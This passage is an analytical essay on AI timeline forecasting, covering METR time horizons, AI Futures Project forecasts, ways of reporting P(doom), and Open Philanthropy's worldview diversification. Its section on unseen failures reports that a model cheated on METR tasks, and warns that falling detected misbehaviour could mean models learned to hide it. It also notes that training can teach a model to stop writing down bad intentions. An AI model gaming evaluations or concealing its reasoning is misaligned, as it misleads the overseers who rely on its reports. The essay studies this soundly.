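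In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, and its median was 2043. In 2025 John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version, which moved the median to 2030.

Yudkowsky was probably right that 2050 was too late, and his Go example challenged the assumption that turned out to be wrong. But he expected researchers to abandon the approach Cotra was extrapolating, and so far they have mostly scaled it up and refined it. "Never works" also seems too harsh for a model that gives a reasonable answer once its growth rates are corrected. Still, correcting a forecast is easier after seeing the data, and 2030 could be wrong too.

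The record of Cotra's model doesn't clearly favor either causal models or trend lines. The model, which Kokotajlo listed as both an inside view and an outside view, uses several trends as inputs to a causal account of how computing power becomes ability. The account has held up well, but one of the trends was badly wrong. Cotra also gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, had warned that the model was overconfident because it treated important growth rates as fixed instead of uncertain.

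### Yudkowsky, Christiano and the olympiad

In 2021 Yudkowsky also debated takeoff speeds with Paul Christiano. Christiano expected AI to change the world quickly but along fairly smooth curves, since progress is usually continuous in areas where many people are already working. Yudkowsky expected bigger jumps. In a conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been, and asked him how he pictured the graph of chess programs' quality over time. In a later conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari video games from very little play. If the report was true, he thought it refuted Christiano's view as applied to modern AI.

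Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on. Yudkowsky named some events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win until the end of the world was close.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did disagree about how well AI would do at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025 and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had put the chance of gold at 16% or more.

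In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard, and Christiano confirmed that the prediction had come true. But Cotra pointed out on the blog Planned Obsolescence that every AI system failed that year's sixth problem, usually the hardest.

Christiano had worked out beforehand how strongly each result would count as evidence. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so a win would have a likelihood ratio of 2. If Joan had trusted the two men equally and judged them by this question alone, she would now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, she would have favoured Christiano by only 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1. Christiano later agreed that even 2 to 1 was too large an update to recommend to other people, because neither of them had thought very carefully about the question.

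Yudkowsky won the comparison, but both men thought gold was unlikely, and both got a worse Brier score than a forecast of 50% would have. A commenter who posted 30% did better than either of them.

The result is also weak evidence about whether to trust trends or causal models. Christiano explained in advance that there was almost no trend to extend, because few people had worked on the problem. He had looked up past problems and medal thresholds, but he described his number as an intuition about a field he had never worked in. He did think gold would be evidence about bigger questions, and expected it to raise his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30% to 50% and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Each of those changes roughly doubles the odds. Someone starting at even odds would need five independent results of that strength to reach more than 95%,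 and two AI successes in mathematics are hardly independent.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known trend line in AI forecasting comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and measure or estimate how long skilled people take to do them. They then give the tasks to an AI system and fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve passes 50% is the system's *time horizon*. A horizon of five hours means the AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours, though the AI may finish them much sooner.

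In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time of the horizon at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026 the longest reported horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. A year of growth would take it to about 16 hours at the long-run rate and about 31 hours at the 2025 rate. Someone who extends a trend has to decide which years to count, much as Joan had to choose a reference class.

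Cotra's forecast that month fell between the two. Her median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). In her forecasts for 2025, she had instead overestimated progress on most benchmarks, though she underestimated the leading companies' revenue, expecting about $17 billion a year when it reached about $30 billion.

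It soon became hard to tell how accurate the new guess was. METR had few very long tasks, so its estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. In June, METR (2026) reported that it couldn't give a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and over 270 if it counted them as successes. High reliability is even harder to measure. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) calculated that it would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths to find the length of task an AI completes 99% of the time.

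Outsiders have been able to check much of METR's work, as advocates of black-box evidence would hope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *How to game the METR plot* objects that people in AI safety were changing their timelines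 and research priorities because of a graph that depended, in 2025, on just 14 tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's latest results and warned that AI's abilities were getting harder to measure. METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that AI was weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

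The trend line was right about the direction and roughly right about the pace for several years. In 2026 the long-run trend line was too slow, and METR could no longer measure the leading models precisely enough to say by how much.

### How the two methods look in December 2026

Mathematics was a harder test for trend lines, which need several earlier results. AI reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and the gold-medal standard in 2025, so forecasters had only one medal-level result to extrapolate from before gold.

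A simple causal model better explains why AI improved so quickly at mathematics. Companies improve their AI systems partly through *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries many answers and the training process strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works best when a computer can check the answers, as it often can in coding and mathematics, and less well when success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. That fits both the olympiad results and METR's disappointment with the AI-designed tests. But the causal model only predicts which abilities should improve first, not when, and it is easier to pick the right causal explanation once the results are known.

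Given this record, I would trust a trend line more than a causal model to forecast the next year or two of something people already measure, though I would still expect large errors. A causal model is more useful for judging which abilities the trend covers and what could change it. I would not put much confidence in either method's predictions of dates ten years away.

Most working forecasts combine causal models and trend lines. The AI Futures Project's model starts from METR's trend and allows for slower growth if developers run short of chips, money or electricity, and faster growth as AI does more of the research. Kokotajlo, who works on the model, calls it "gearsy" and adds that some people would call it "inside-viewy", a term he dislikes. The forecasters then adjust the model's result for what it leaves out.

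Combining causal models with trend lines doesn't remove the weaknesses of either. Between April and December 2025, the group's median date for the full automation of coding moved three to five years later. Changes to the model, mainly to the estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research, accounted for more of this shift than new data did, and the data had hardly surprised anyone.

The trend also needs interpretation. Kokotajlo notes that horizons have grown faster since 2024 and sees two possible reasons. Companies may have rapidly expanded their use of reinforcement learning, which they can't keep doing at that pace, so growth should slow again. Or the faster growth could be the start of an acceleration that continues until AI can handle tasks of any length. He thinks the first explanation is more likely, but the data fit both.

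The group's rule of thumb is that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's data go back to 2019, so Joan could reasonably extend the trend to about the end of 2032, the date in her question, but not much further. The graph doesn't show what horizon an AI needs before it can do all the research work of a leading laboratory, so she would still have to decide that herself.

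### Failures that nobody has seen

Trend lines are less help with many worries about alignment than with timelines, which concern abilities that people can test as they develop. Suppose Joan fears that an AI will behave well only while people can correct it. If nobody has seen this happen, she has no trend to extend. A long record of good behaviour wouldn't reassure her much, because she would expect the same record whether or not her fear was justified.

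A downward trend in detected misbehaviour could mean that models are becoming safer or that they are getting better at hiding it. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives an example. The model cheated often and fairly openly, and METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour. But METR said it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

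To tell these apart, researchers need a causal model of what training rewards. For example, if developers punish a model for writing down bad intentions in its reasoning, they may teach it to stop writing them down. Researchers can test parts of the causal model without waiting for a disaster. In the exercise Hubinger proposed, someone hides a flaw in a language model and others try to find it. Repeating this with more capable models would produce a trend in how often people catch a flaw they know is there, but not in how often models develop such flaws by themselves.

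## How forecasters and researchers report the two credences

Most people who give a date for advanced AI, or a probability that it will end in disaster, give a single number. The AI Futures Project's forecasters publish both the dates their model produces and the dates they believe after adjusting them, so readers can see what they corrected for and by how much.

### The model's date and the forecaster's date

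In December 2025 the AI Futures Project used a model to forecast when AI would be able to replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, entered his own estimates for the model's inputs and got a median of late 2030. He then moved his median to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes and because a shortage of training data might slow progress in a way the model didn't represent. He gave an 80% chance that the date would fall between mid-2027 and 2085. The upper end of the model's 80% range was 2062.

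Kokotajlo kept the model's median of late 2029 but widened the range around it. He felt that full automation of coding couldn't be more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five, but he trusted the model more than this feeling. He also had private information that pointed to earlier dates, while general caution pointed to later ones. He gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI still wouldn't exist in 2050.

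Adjusting for a model's flaws can make a forecast earlier or later. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland's median for full coding automation is about a year and a half later than the model's, but his median for AI that matches or beats the top experts at nearly every mental task is about a year and a half earlier. The model left out the possibility that AI would automate hardware research and much of the economy, which he expected to speed up the later stage.

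### What these forecasters mean by "all-things-considered"

Lifland and Kokotajlo call their adjusted forecasts "all-things-considered", but they don't use the term quite as Aird does. They adjusted mainly for possible errors in their model, not for other people's opinions. The model's output resembles Joan's 65%, and the adjusted forecast is closer in kind to her 50% than to her 35%.

The AI Futures Project considered deferring to experts but decided to form its own forecast, because the experts disagreed with each other and mostly seemed not to have thought deeply about the question. A 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. If Lifland had averaged the survey's median with his own median for AGI, the start of 2035, he would have said 2041 or about 2075, depending on the survey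 question's wording. The label "all-things-considered" isn't wrong, since someone can consider other people's opinions and then give them almost no weight. But a reader who knew only Aird's definition would assume that the forecasters had moved their estimates towards the experts'.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a simple forecast in which some deference entered through the model's inputs. The forecast is based on how much faster programmers work with AI's help. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had made them twice as fast (a gain of 1) and that full automation would correspond to twenty times as fast (a gain of 19), so the gain has to double a little over four times. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, but Kokotajlo used five months, partly deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt. This moved the date of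 full automation from about November 2027 to about May 2028. Kokotajlo's date therefore partly reflects Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions, even though it looks like the output of a model, and anyone who averages it with their forecasts will count their opinions more than once.

The forecasts also assume that AI will advance as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, as the AI Futures Project explained in August 2026. Until then, its supplementary material had implied that the forecasters allowed for such slowdowns, although some of them were assuming there would be none.

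Suppose Joan's 50% was also conditional on no slowdown, and she thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay AI past 2032. Her unconditional probability would be 0.7 × 50%, or 35%, which is also the number she reached by deferring to her colleagues. Someone who heard only "35%" couldn't tell whether she had adjusted for a possible slowdown or for her colleagues' views.

### Whether the adjustments helped

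Lifland thinks an earlier adjustment of this kind was wise. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The model behind the scenario gave a median of December 2028 for a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone than full coding automation. Lifland gave 2030 instead because he suspected the model was missing something.

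By December 2025 Lifland was glad he had. The old model did not account for software research getting harder as the easy ideas run out, and it had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way. With his inputs, the new model gave December 2031. But nobody had built a superhuman coder, so he was checking one forecast against another. Over the next year the forecasts moved earlier again, first in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and then in August.

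| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In August Kokotajlo also became slightly more confident, because three ways of estimating the date gave nearly the same answer. One extended METR's trend, another used the programmers' gains in speed, and the third used AI companies' revenue. But he had supplied the guesses for all three, and the forecasters acknowledged that they might have chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of full coding automation by January 2030 to 60%.

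Three months later METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under even the most aggressive of their August models, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

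All of them now expect AI that can do all of a leading company's research without human researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Joan's question is about almost exactly this milestone, and their date is about five years before her deadline.

If they are right, December 2028 was already too late for a superhuman coder, and Lifland's original adjustment to 2030 moved his forecast in the wrong direction. He was right that the old model contained mistakes, but correcting them also led the forecasters to expect too little help from AI in 2026. An unknown mistake can make a date too early or too late, so it is a better reason to widen a range than to move its middle. Lifland does think that whatever a model leaves out will usually slow things down. That is often true of projects such as building a railway or writing a thesis, but it was a less reliable guide here.

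Deferring more might not have helped. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Similarly, Lifland's median for AGI in 2021 was about 2060, partly because he assumed that people who choose to work on AI safety lean towards early dates. Correcting for that supposed bias probably made his forecast worse. But all these forecasts concern the same burst of progress, and the company leaders' forecasts might be much less accurate in a slower period.

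### Two people with two numbers for doom

The June 2026 post about P(doom) reports an inside view of 100%, because its author has tried to describe in concrete terms how the development of superintelligence could go well and can't do so without assuming some mysterious breakthrough. This is the number meant for averaging. The second number, which allows for what the author might not know, is a lot lower. The post doesn't state it, and jokes in a footnote that it depends on what "doom" means.

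The 100% is hard to use even in an average. If nine other people say 10%, the plain average is 19%. But some methods average the logarithms of people's odds, and a single answer of 100% then makes the group's answer 100%. The author knows that 100% isn't a valid probability. It is useful to hear that someone who has thought hard about the problem can't describe a solution, but people often fail to foresee solutions that others later find. The author could allow for that without considering anyone else's opinion.

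*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* bases its estimate on eleven claims, including that AGI isn't coming soon and that AI won't try to conquer the universe. Someone who doesn't expect doom supposedly has to accept at least one of them. The author gave each claim a probability and arrived at an "inside view" of about 37.5%, then lowered it because it seemed far too high.

That reaction may have been sensible, because small errors add up quickly when many probabilities are multiplied. If the author simply multiplied eleven equal probabilities, each claim would have had about a 91% chance of being false. Lowering each probability to 85% would reduce the answer from 37.5% to about 17%. But a feeling that the answer is too high doesn't show which step is wrong, so it would be more informative to check which of the eleven probabilities look overconfident.

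### Which number to give

When people pool their opinions, each should correct for their own likely mistakes but not for what the others believe, since deferring to the others first would count their views twice. For Joan, that means giving 50%. The labels can mislead here, because someone who had learned to average impressions and avoid all-things-considered credences might use Lifland's late 2030 estimate and ignore his judgement about how far to trust his model.

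Seeing people's models helps explain why they disagree, because a disagreement about one input is much easier to investigate than a disagreement about dates. When a reader asked why Lifland and Kokotajlo differed, a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog first cited their estimates of the current doubling time. Kokotajlo thought it was 4 months, and Lifland thought it was 4.5 months because he gave more weight to a return to slower growth.

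FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, had a similar purpose when it asked researchers for their own models in interviews in 2023 and 2024. If the researchers had deferred to each other in their answers, the field would have looked more united than it was. But the answers they gave may not match what they would bet on.

Bare numbers can help explain a disagreement when they are very far apart. The host of an AI risk debate podcast, replying to the June 2026 post, said that more than a third of the guests give a P(doom) below 10% or above 90%. In one debate, one guest answered above 90% and the other below 0.1%, and the host thought this gap explained most of their disagreement about policy.

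Joan should use her 35% for decisions and bets. Suppose someone offers her a £45 ticket that pays £100 if AI can do all of a leading laboratory's research by the end of 2032. At 50% she would expect to gain £5, but at 35% she would expect to lose £10. If she believes the 35%, she should turn the ticket down, however good her own argument still looks.

A government minister who asks Joan what to prepare for also needs the 35%, along with a range of dates and any conditions. Joan could add that her own reasoning suggests 50%, so that the minister knows the experts disagree. The range may matter more than either number. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disagrees with the AI Futures Project and thinks AI is somewhat less than 50% likely to take over AI research in 2027. But Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when progress takes longer.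 A minister could act on that advice without deciding whose estimate is better.

The minister should also ask what changed the forecasters' minds. Lifland and colleagues say METR's report influenced them more than anything else, and Mowshowitz says many people revised their timelines in response to it. If ten forecasters shortened their timelines that month, their revisions may together add only a little to the evidence in the report.

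### Keeping score of impressions

The AI Futures Project's tables list the models' outputs beside the adjusted forecasts, so once the milestones arrive, anyone can check whether the adjustments made the forecasts more accurate. This is close to Grace's 2017 proposal to score impressions and beliefs separately.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the things they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. In August, Kokotajlo used the revised estimate to forecast that full coding automation would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at that pace.

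However, a score for impressions can reward people who secretly defer. Suppose events like the one Joan is forecasting happen 30% of the time, and her nine colleagues all say 20%. If she gives her honest impression of 50%, her expected Brier score is 0.250. If she secretly defers and says 22%, her score improves to 0.216. But deferring also moves the group's average from 23% to 20.2%, which worsens the group's expected score from 0.215 to 0.220. A fair record of her impressions would therefore also include how much her answers improved the group's forecast.

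### Numbers that reach the wrong audience

In January 2026, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast of AI's possible destruction of humanity. According to the AI Futures Project, several of the papers had compared two different kinds of number. The old number was 2027, the year the forecasters had considered most likely when they published their scenario. The new one was the date on the project's website, which came from the model with Lifland's inputs, not Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

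The most likely year can be much earlier than the median. If a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029, 10% to 2030 and the rest to later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median falls in 2030. The website said whose inputs it was using, so the newspapers could have avoided the mistake. But people can easily take 2027 as the forecast when the scenario is called *AI 2027*. The project has since added an explanation and changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs first.

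An alarming impression is even easier to misuse. A journalist could accurately quote the June 2026 post as giving a 100% chance of doom, and readers would conclude that its author was certain. People who publish such a number should explain it in the same sentence, because a quotation may leave out the next sentence. Readers would learn more from "I can't think of a way this goes well, but I may be missing something" than from the number.

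Some forecasters don't say which of the two credences they are reporting. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027 without making clear how likely it considers this. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but has to work out what would count as success before arguing that the prediction will probably fail. *Stop talking about p(doom)* argues for dropping that term altogether, partly because listeners can't tell whether a speaker means an inside view or a final probability, or even which disaster the speaker has in mind.

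A low P(doom) can also give listeners the wrong idea of what the speaker recommends. The June 2026 post describes people who report a low number because they assume humanity will see the danger and slow down. They think racing ahead would be extremely dangerous, but a listener who hears only their number will probably conclude there is little to worry about. They should report their probability of doom given full-speed development and, separately, their probability of a slowdown.

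An all-things-considered credence can protect a weak argument from criticism. If someone finds a mistake in Joan's model, she can say that her 35% mostly reflects her colleagues' opinions, and if someone questions their judgement, she can point to her model. Lifland makes it harder for himself to dodge criticism this way by publishing a list of the adjustments he considered. Nobody can check Kokotajlo's private information, but he said which way it moved his credence and promised to return to the question within a few months.

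Having two numbers also lets a person claim credit afterwards for whichever looks better. If AI can do all of a leading laboratory's research by the end of 2032, Joan could remind everyone that she said 50%. If it can't, she could say that she would have bet at 35%. To prevent this, she could write down both numbers, what each is for and which one she wants people to use to score her forecasts.

A forecaster should also date her credences and say how much thought went into them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* first placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After checking the numbers more carefully, the commenter found that their views were close to Lifland's and admitted that "my views aren't that stable on reflection". If rechecking can change a forecast that much, a change of a few months between updates may not mean that anything has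 happened in the world.

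## Funding several worldviews instead of one averaged credence

Joan has to accept or refuse her job offer, so she needs a single probability to act on. A foundation with hundreds of millions of dollars to give away can instead fund work based on beliefs that contradict each other. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which Cotra wrote her report on biological anchors, had adopted this approach by 2016. It calls the approach *worldview diversification* and divides its resources among several sets of beliefs and values rather than acting on one combined estimate. The organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025) and still works this way.

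### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had already explained much of the reasoning in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), a post on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *sequence thinking*, you build one model of the world, make your best guess about each part and accept whatever conclusion follows. In *cluster thinking*, you look at a decision from several perspectives and weight each one's conclusion by how reliable that perspective is.

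Karnofsky compares Charity A, which vaccinates children against rotavirus, with Charity B, which does basic research that might make eventual space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar and then adjusts for doubts. The estimate for B falls by 95% because its work is speculative, by 75% because the organisation may be less competent, by 80% because experts prefer A, and by another 95% because charities like A have a better record. Together these cuts divide the estimate by 8,000, but B's estimate is still higher than A's because space colonies could hold so many people.

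A cluster thinker considers the same facts and chooses A. The calculation counts in B's favour, but because it is so uncertain, its weight is limited, however large the answer. Karnofsky calls this "sandboxing". An uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty would get no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is ten times as promising.

One reason for the cap is that a single bad estimate can ruin a long calculation. Robin Hanson listed ten propositions that together imply you should sign up for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. He gave each a probability between 50% and 80%. If all ten were 65%, the chance that they all hold would be about 1.3%. If the correct probability for one of them were 1 in 100,000 and the rest stayed at 65%, the chance would be about 1 in 5 million. Karnofsky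 also thinks expert opinion is often a good guide to "which way the arguments I haven't thought of yet will point".

Karnofsky counts expert opinion, track records and suspicion of strange conclusions as "outside views", a broad usage that Kokotajlo later criticised. In cluster thinking, these usually outweigh an uncertain inside view. The result can resemble an all-things-considered credence, but Karnofsky points out that a cluster thinker often reaches a decision without settling on any probability. For example, someone could choose Charity A without having an opinion on how likely space colonisation is.

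Cluster thinking caps the weight given to uncertain arguments, which makes it hard to argue with. Karnofsky describes telling people that he sees no problem with their reasoning but isn't giving it much weight. He advises them to make the argument less uncertain, for example by finding a different line of reasoning that reaches the same conclusion. The cap can also hold back good arguments. Karnofsky admits that he at first gave too little weight to other people's arguments about global catastrophic risks because he hadn't realised how thoroughly they had researched them. He uses sequence thinking to investigate and find new ideas, and mostly saves cluster thinking for the final choice.

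### How a 5% credence can take the whole budget

Suppose a funder gives 5% credence to a worldview on which option X does 1,000 units of good per dollar and option Y does none. The funder gives the other 95% to a worldview on which X does 1 unit per dollar and Y does 10. The expected good per dollar is

X: 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 1 ≈ 51

Y: 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

A funder who maximises expected value will therefore spend everything on X, even though X is the better choice only if a worldview the funder gives 5% credence is true. Lowering that credence to 1% wouldn't change the decision, since X has the higher expected value at any credence above about 0.9%. The table compares ways of spending a $100 million budget, including a split in proportion to credence.

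| Spending | Good done if the 5% worldview is right (millions of units) | Good done if the 95% worldview is right | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million on X | 100,000 | 100 | 5,095 |
| $100 million on Y | 0 | 1,000 | 950 |
| $5 million on X, $95 million on Y | 5,000 | 955 | 1,157 |

The split does almost as much good as possible if the likelier worldview is right, and still does a lot if that worldview is wrong. But by the funder's figures, the split gives up more than three quarters of the expected good.

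Karnofsky worried about choices with similar proportions. His *Worldview Diversification* (2016) uses GiveWell's estimate that its top charity could save a year of human life for about $100. It also uses Open Philanthropy's estimate that campaigns against cages could give a hen the equivalent of an extra year of life for about one cent. If a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If the person's year matters 100 times more, they do 100 times as much good, and if hens don't matter, they do none.

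An investor might diversify to avoid losing everything. Karnofsky rejects that reason for a foundation, because failing to do any good isn't especially bad in the way that going bankrupt is. He wanted Open Philanthropy to be willing to fail if the possible benefits were large enough, so he needed other reasons to diversify.

### Reasons for dividing the money

One reason to split funding among several worldviews is that each extra dollar given to the same one usually achieves less. Karnofsky guessed that in causes such as AI risk, once the best opportunities had funding, giving ten times as much would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget would do 5 units of good in the best one and 1 unit in each of the others. Splitting the budget equally would do 14 units of good, while giving it all to the best worldview would, by Karnofsky's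 ratio, do 10.

Karnofsky acknowledges that this argument works best when the worldviews are fairly close in expected value. Under the same rule about diminishing returns, the funder in the example of X and Y would put about 92% into X and 8% into Y, nearly the reverse of a split by credence. A commenter on *The train to crazy town*, a 2026 defence of worldview diversification, argues that maximising expected value already leads to diversification if people model diminishing returns properly. Another commenter replies that almost all donors in effective altruism give too little for their returns to diminish noticeably.

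The second reason is that worldviews may have no common unit. The calculation for X and Y assumed that the 1,000 units on one worldview are comparable to the 10 on the other. Suppose the funder instead measures each option as a share of the best that its worldview offers. On the first worldview, X scores 1 and Y scores 0. On the second, X scores 0.1 and Y scores 1. The expected values are now about 0.15 for X and 0.95 for Y, so all the money goes to Y, even though the facts and the credences haven't changed.

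Karnofsky's *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (2018) uses people and chickens to illustrate the problem. If you fix the value of a human life and are unsure how much a chicken is worth, even a modest credence that chickens matter can direct most of the money to chickens. If you instead fix the value of a chicken's life and are unsure how much more a person is worth, a modest credence that people matter astronomically more directs the money to people. Karnofsky found the first method more intuitive but knew of no clear principle for choosing between them.

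Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, its current explanation of the practice, treats this as the most compelling reason to diversify but says the underlying philosophical position is controversial. This reason explains why a funder might distrust the 51 and the 9.5. It doesn't by itself show that the funder should split the money, since a funder who can't compare two worldviews also can't show that a split is better than choosing one.

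Karnofsky's third reason comes from imagining that each worldview belongs to a different person, and that these people agree how to use their money before they know how much each will have. Suppose there are ten of them, each cares about one cause, and each is equally likely to end up with all the money. If the winner spends it all on their own cause, it does 2 units of good there, so each person can expect an average of 0.2 units for their cause. If they agree to share the money equally, each cause gets 1 unit for certain, so all ten have reason to agree. The agreement is imaginary, though, so a funder still has to decide which worldviews to include, and the result depends on that choice.

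The remaining reasons are practical. Employees need years to learn a field, so a foundation that already works in several can move quickly when it changes its mind. Karnofsky had recently changed his own mind about the risks from advanced AI, as he described in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). Funding a range of causes also helps a foundation judge how well it chooses. The failure of a single long shot would reveal very little, but if a foundation backs ten, each with an independent 20% chance of success, there is only an 11% chance that they all fail, so ten failures would suggest that it is choosing badly.

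These benefits depend on how much the funder gives. Karnofsky doesn't recommend the practice to someone who gives $100,000 a year, or to anyone who is highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

### Distrusting the calculation

In *The train to crazy town* (2026), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell accepts that maximising expected value across moral theories may suit an ideal agent, but thinks ordinary people make too many mistakes to do it safely. As a warning, he cites a well-known effective altruist who said he would accept a 49% chance of destroying the world in return for a 51% chance of doubling its value. The world would have about a 0.1% chance of surviving ten such bets. Giving each credible worldview a limited share of funding prevents any one of them from dominating the rest, while leaving some money for causes that people guided by common sense overlook.

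Alexander Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving, put a similar thought more bluntly in a discussion of such arguments: "I just trust philosophy a little bit less." The quote appears in *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, a forum post that tries to derive the practice from a formal model.

A funder who distrusts their own reasoning about the 1,000 in the first worldview may have as much reason to distrust the 5% credence used to split the budget. But an error in the 5% does less damage because it only affects a share of the money. If the right credence was 2%, the funder has misplaced $3 million of the $100 million, whereas under the original calculation an error in the 1,000 could misdirect the entire sum.

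Karnofsky's uncertainty also came partly from noticing that intelligent, reasonable people knew the arguments for each worldview and still rejected it. The case for epistemic modesty rests on similar reasoning, but someone who is epistemically modest would average people's opinions and act on the result. Karnofsky concluded that a funder should instead divide the money among several worldviews.

### Who decides the shares

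In 2018 Karnofsky proposed dividing the money into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants. He considered three main worldviews, one focused on the long-term future and two on the nearer future, of which one included animals and the other didn't. He called an equal split a "blunt and unprincipled approach" and wanted to consider how plausible each worldview was, how much was at stake if it was right, and what deals its supporters might have made with supporters of the others. Interested staff would each write down their preferred division and discuss their differences, but the donors would make the final decision.

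Karnofsky expected that more than half the money would probably go to work aimed at the long-term future, and about 10% to "straightforward charity" of the kind GiveWell recommends. He expected the long-term future to get the larger share even though he was still sceptical of the moral view that most strongly supports such work, which gives great weight to creating future people. He thought that view might be right, that an enormous amount would be at stake if it was, and that other donors were neglecting it.

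Coefficient Giving now uses four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an approach that includes animals. It generally divides money among them according to how credible it finds each one overall. It says it has no precise formula, and accepts that it will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard".

Critics can fairly call the resulting shares arbitrary. If the funder divided its money equally, the share for preventing catastrophes would have dropped from a third to a quarter when the list grew from three worldviews to four, even if catastrophes had not become less important. Dividing by credence avoids this, because splitting a worldview in two also splits its credence. But a funder then has to assign a credence to a mix of moral values, factual beliefs and ideas about method. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that these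 are sometimes very difficult to disentangle.

Different worldviews can also justify the same work. In 2018 Karnofsky put AI risk under the long-term future, but noted that some work on global catastrophes might be justified by its benefits to people alive today. That is more plausible now that some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. If two buckets could each fund the same alignment grant, the choice of bucket affects how much money each has left for other grants.

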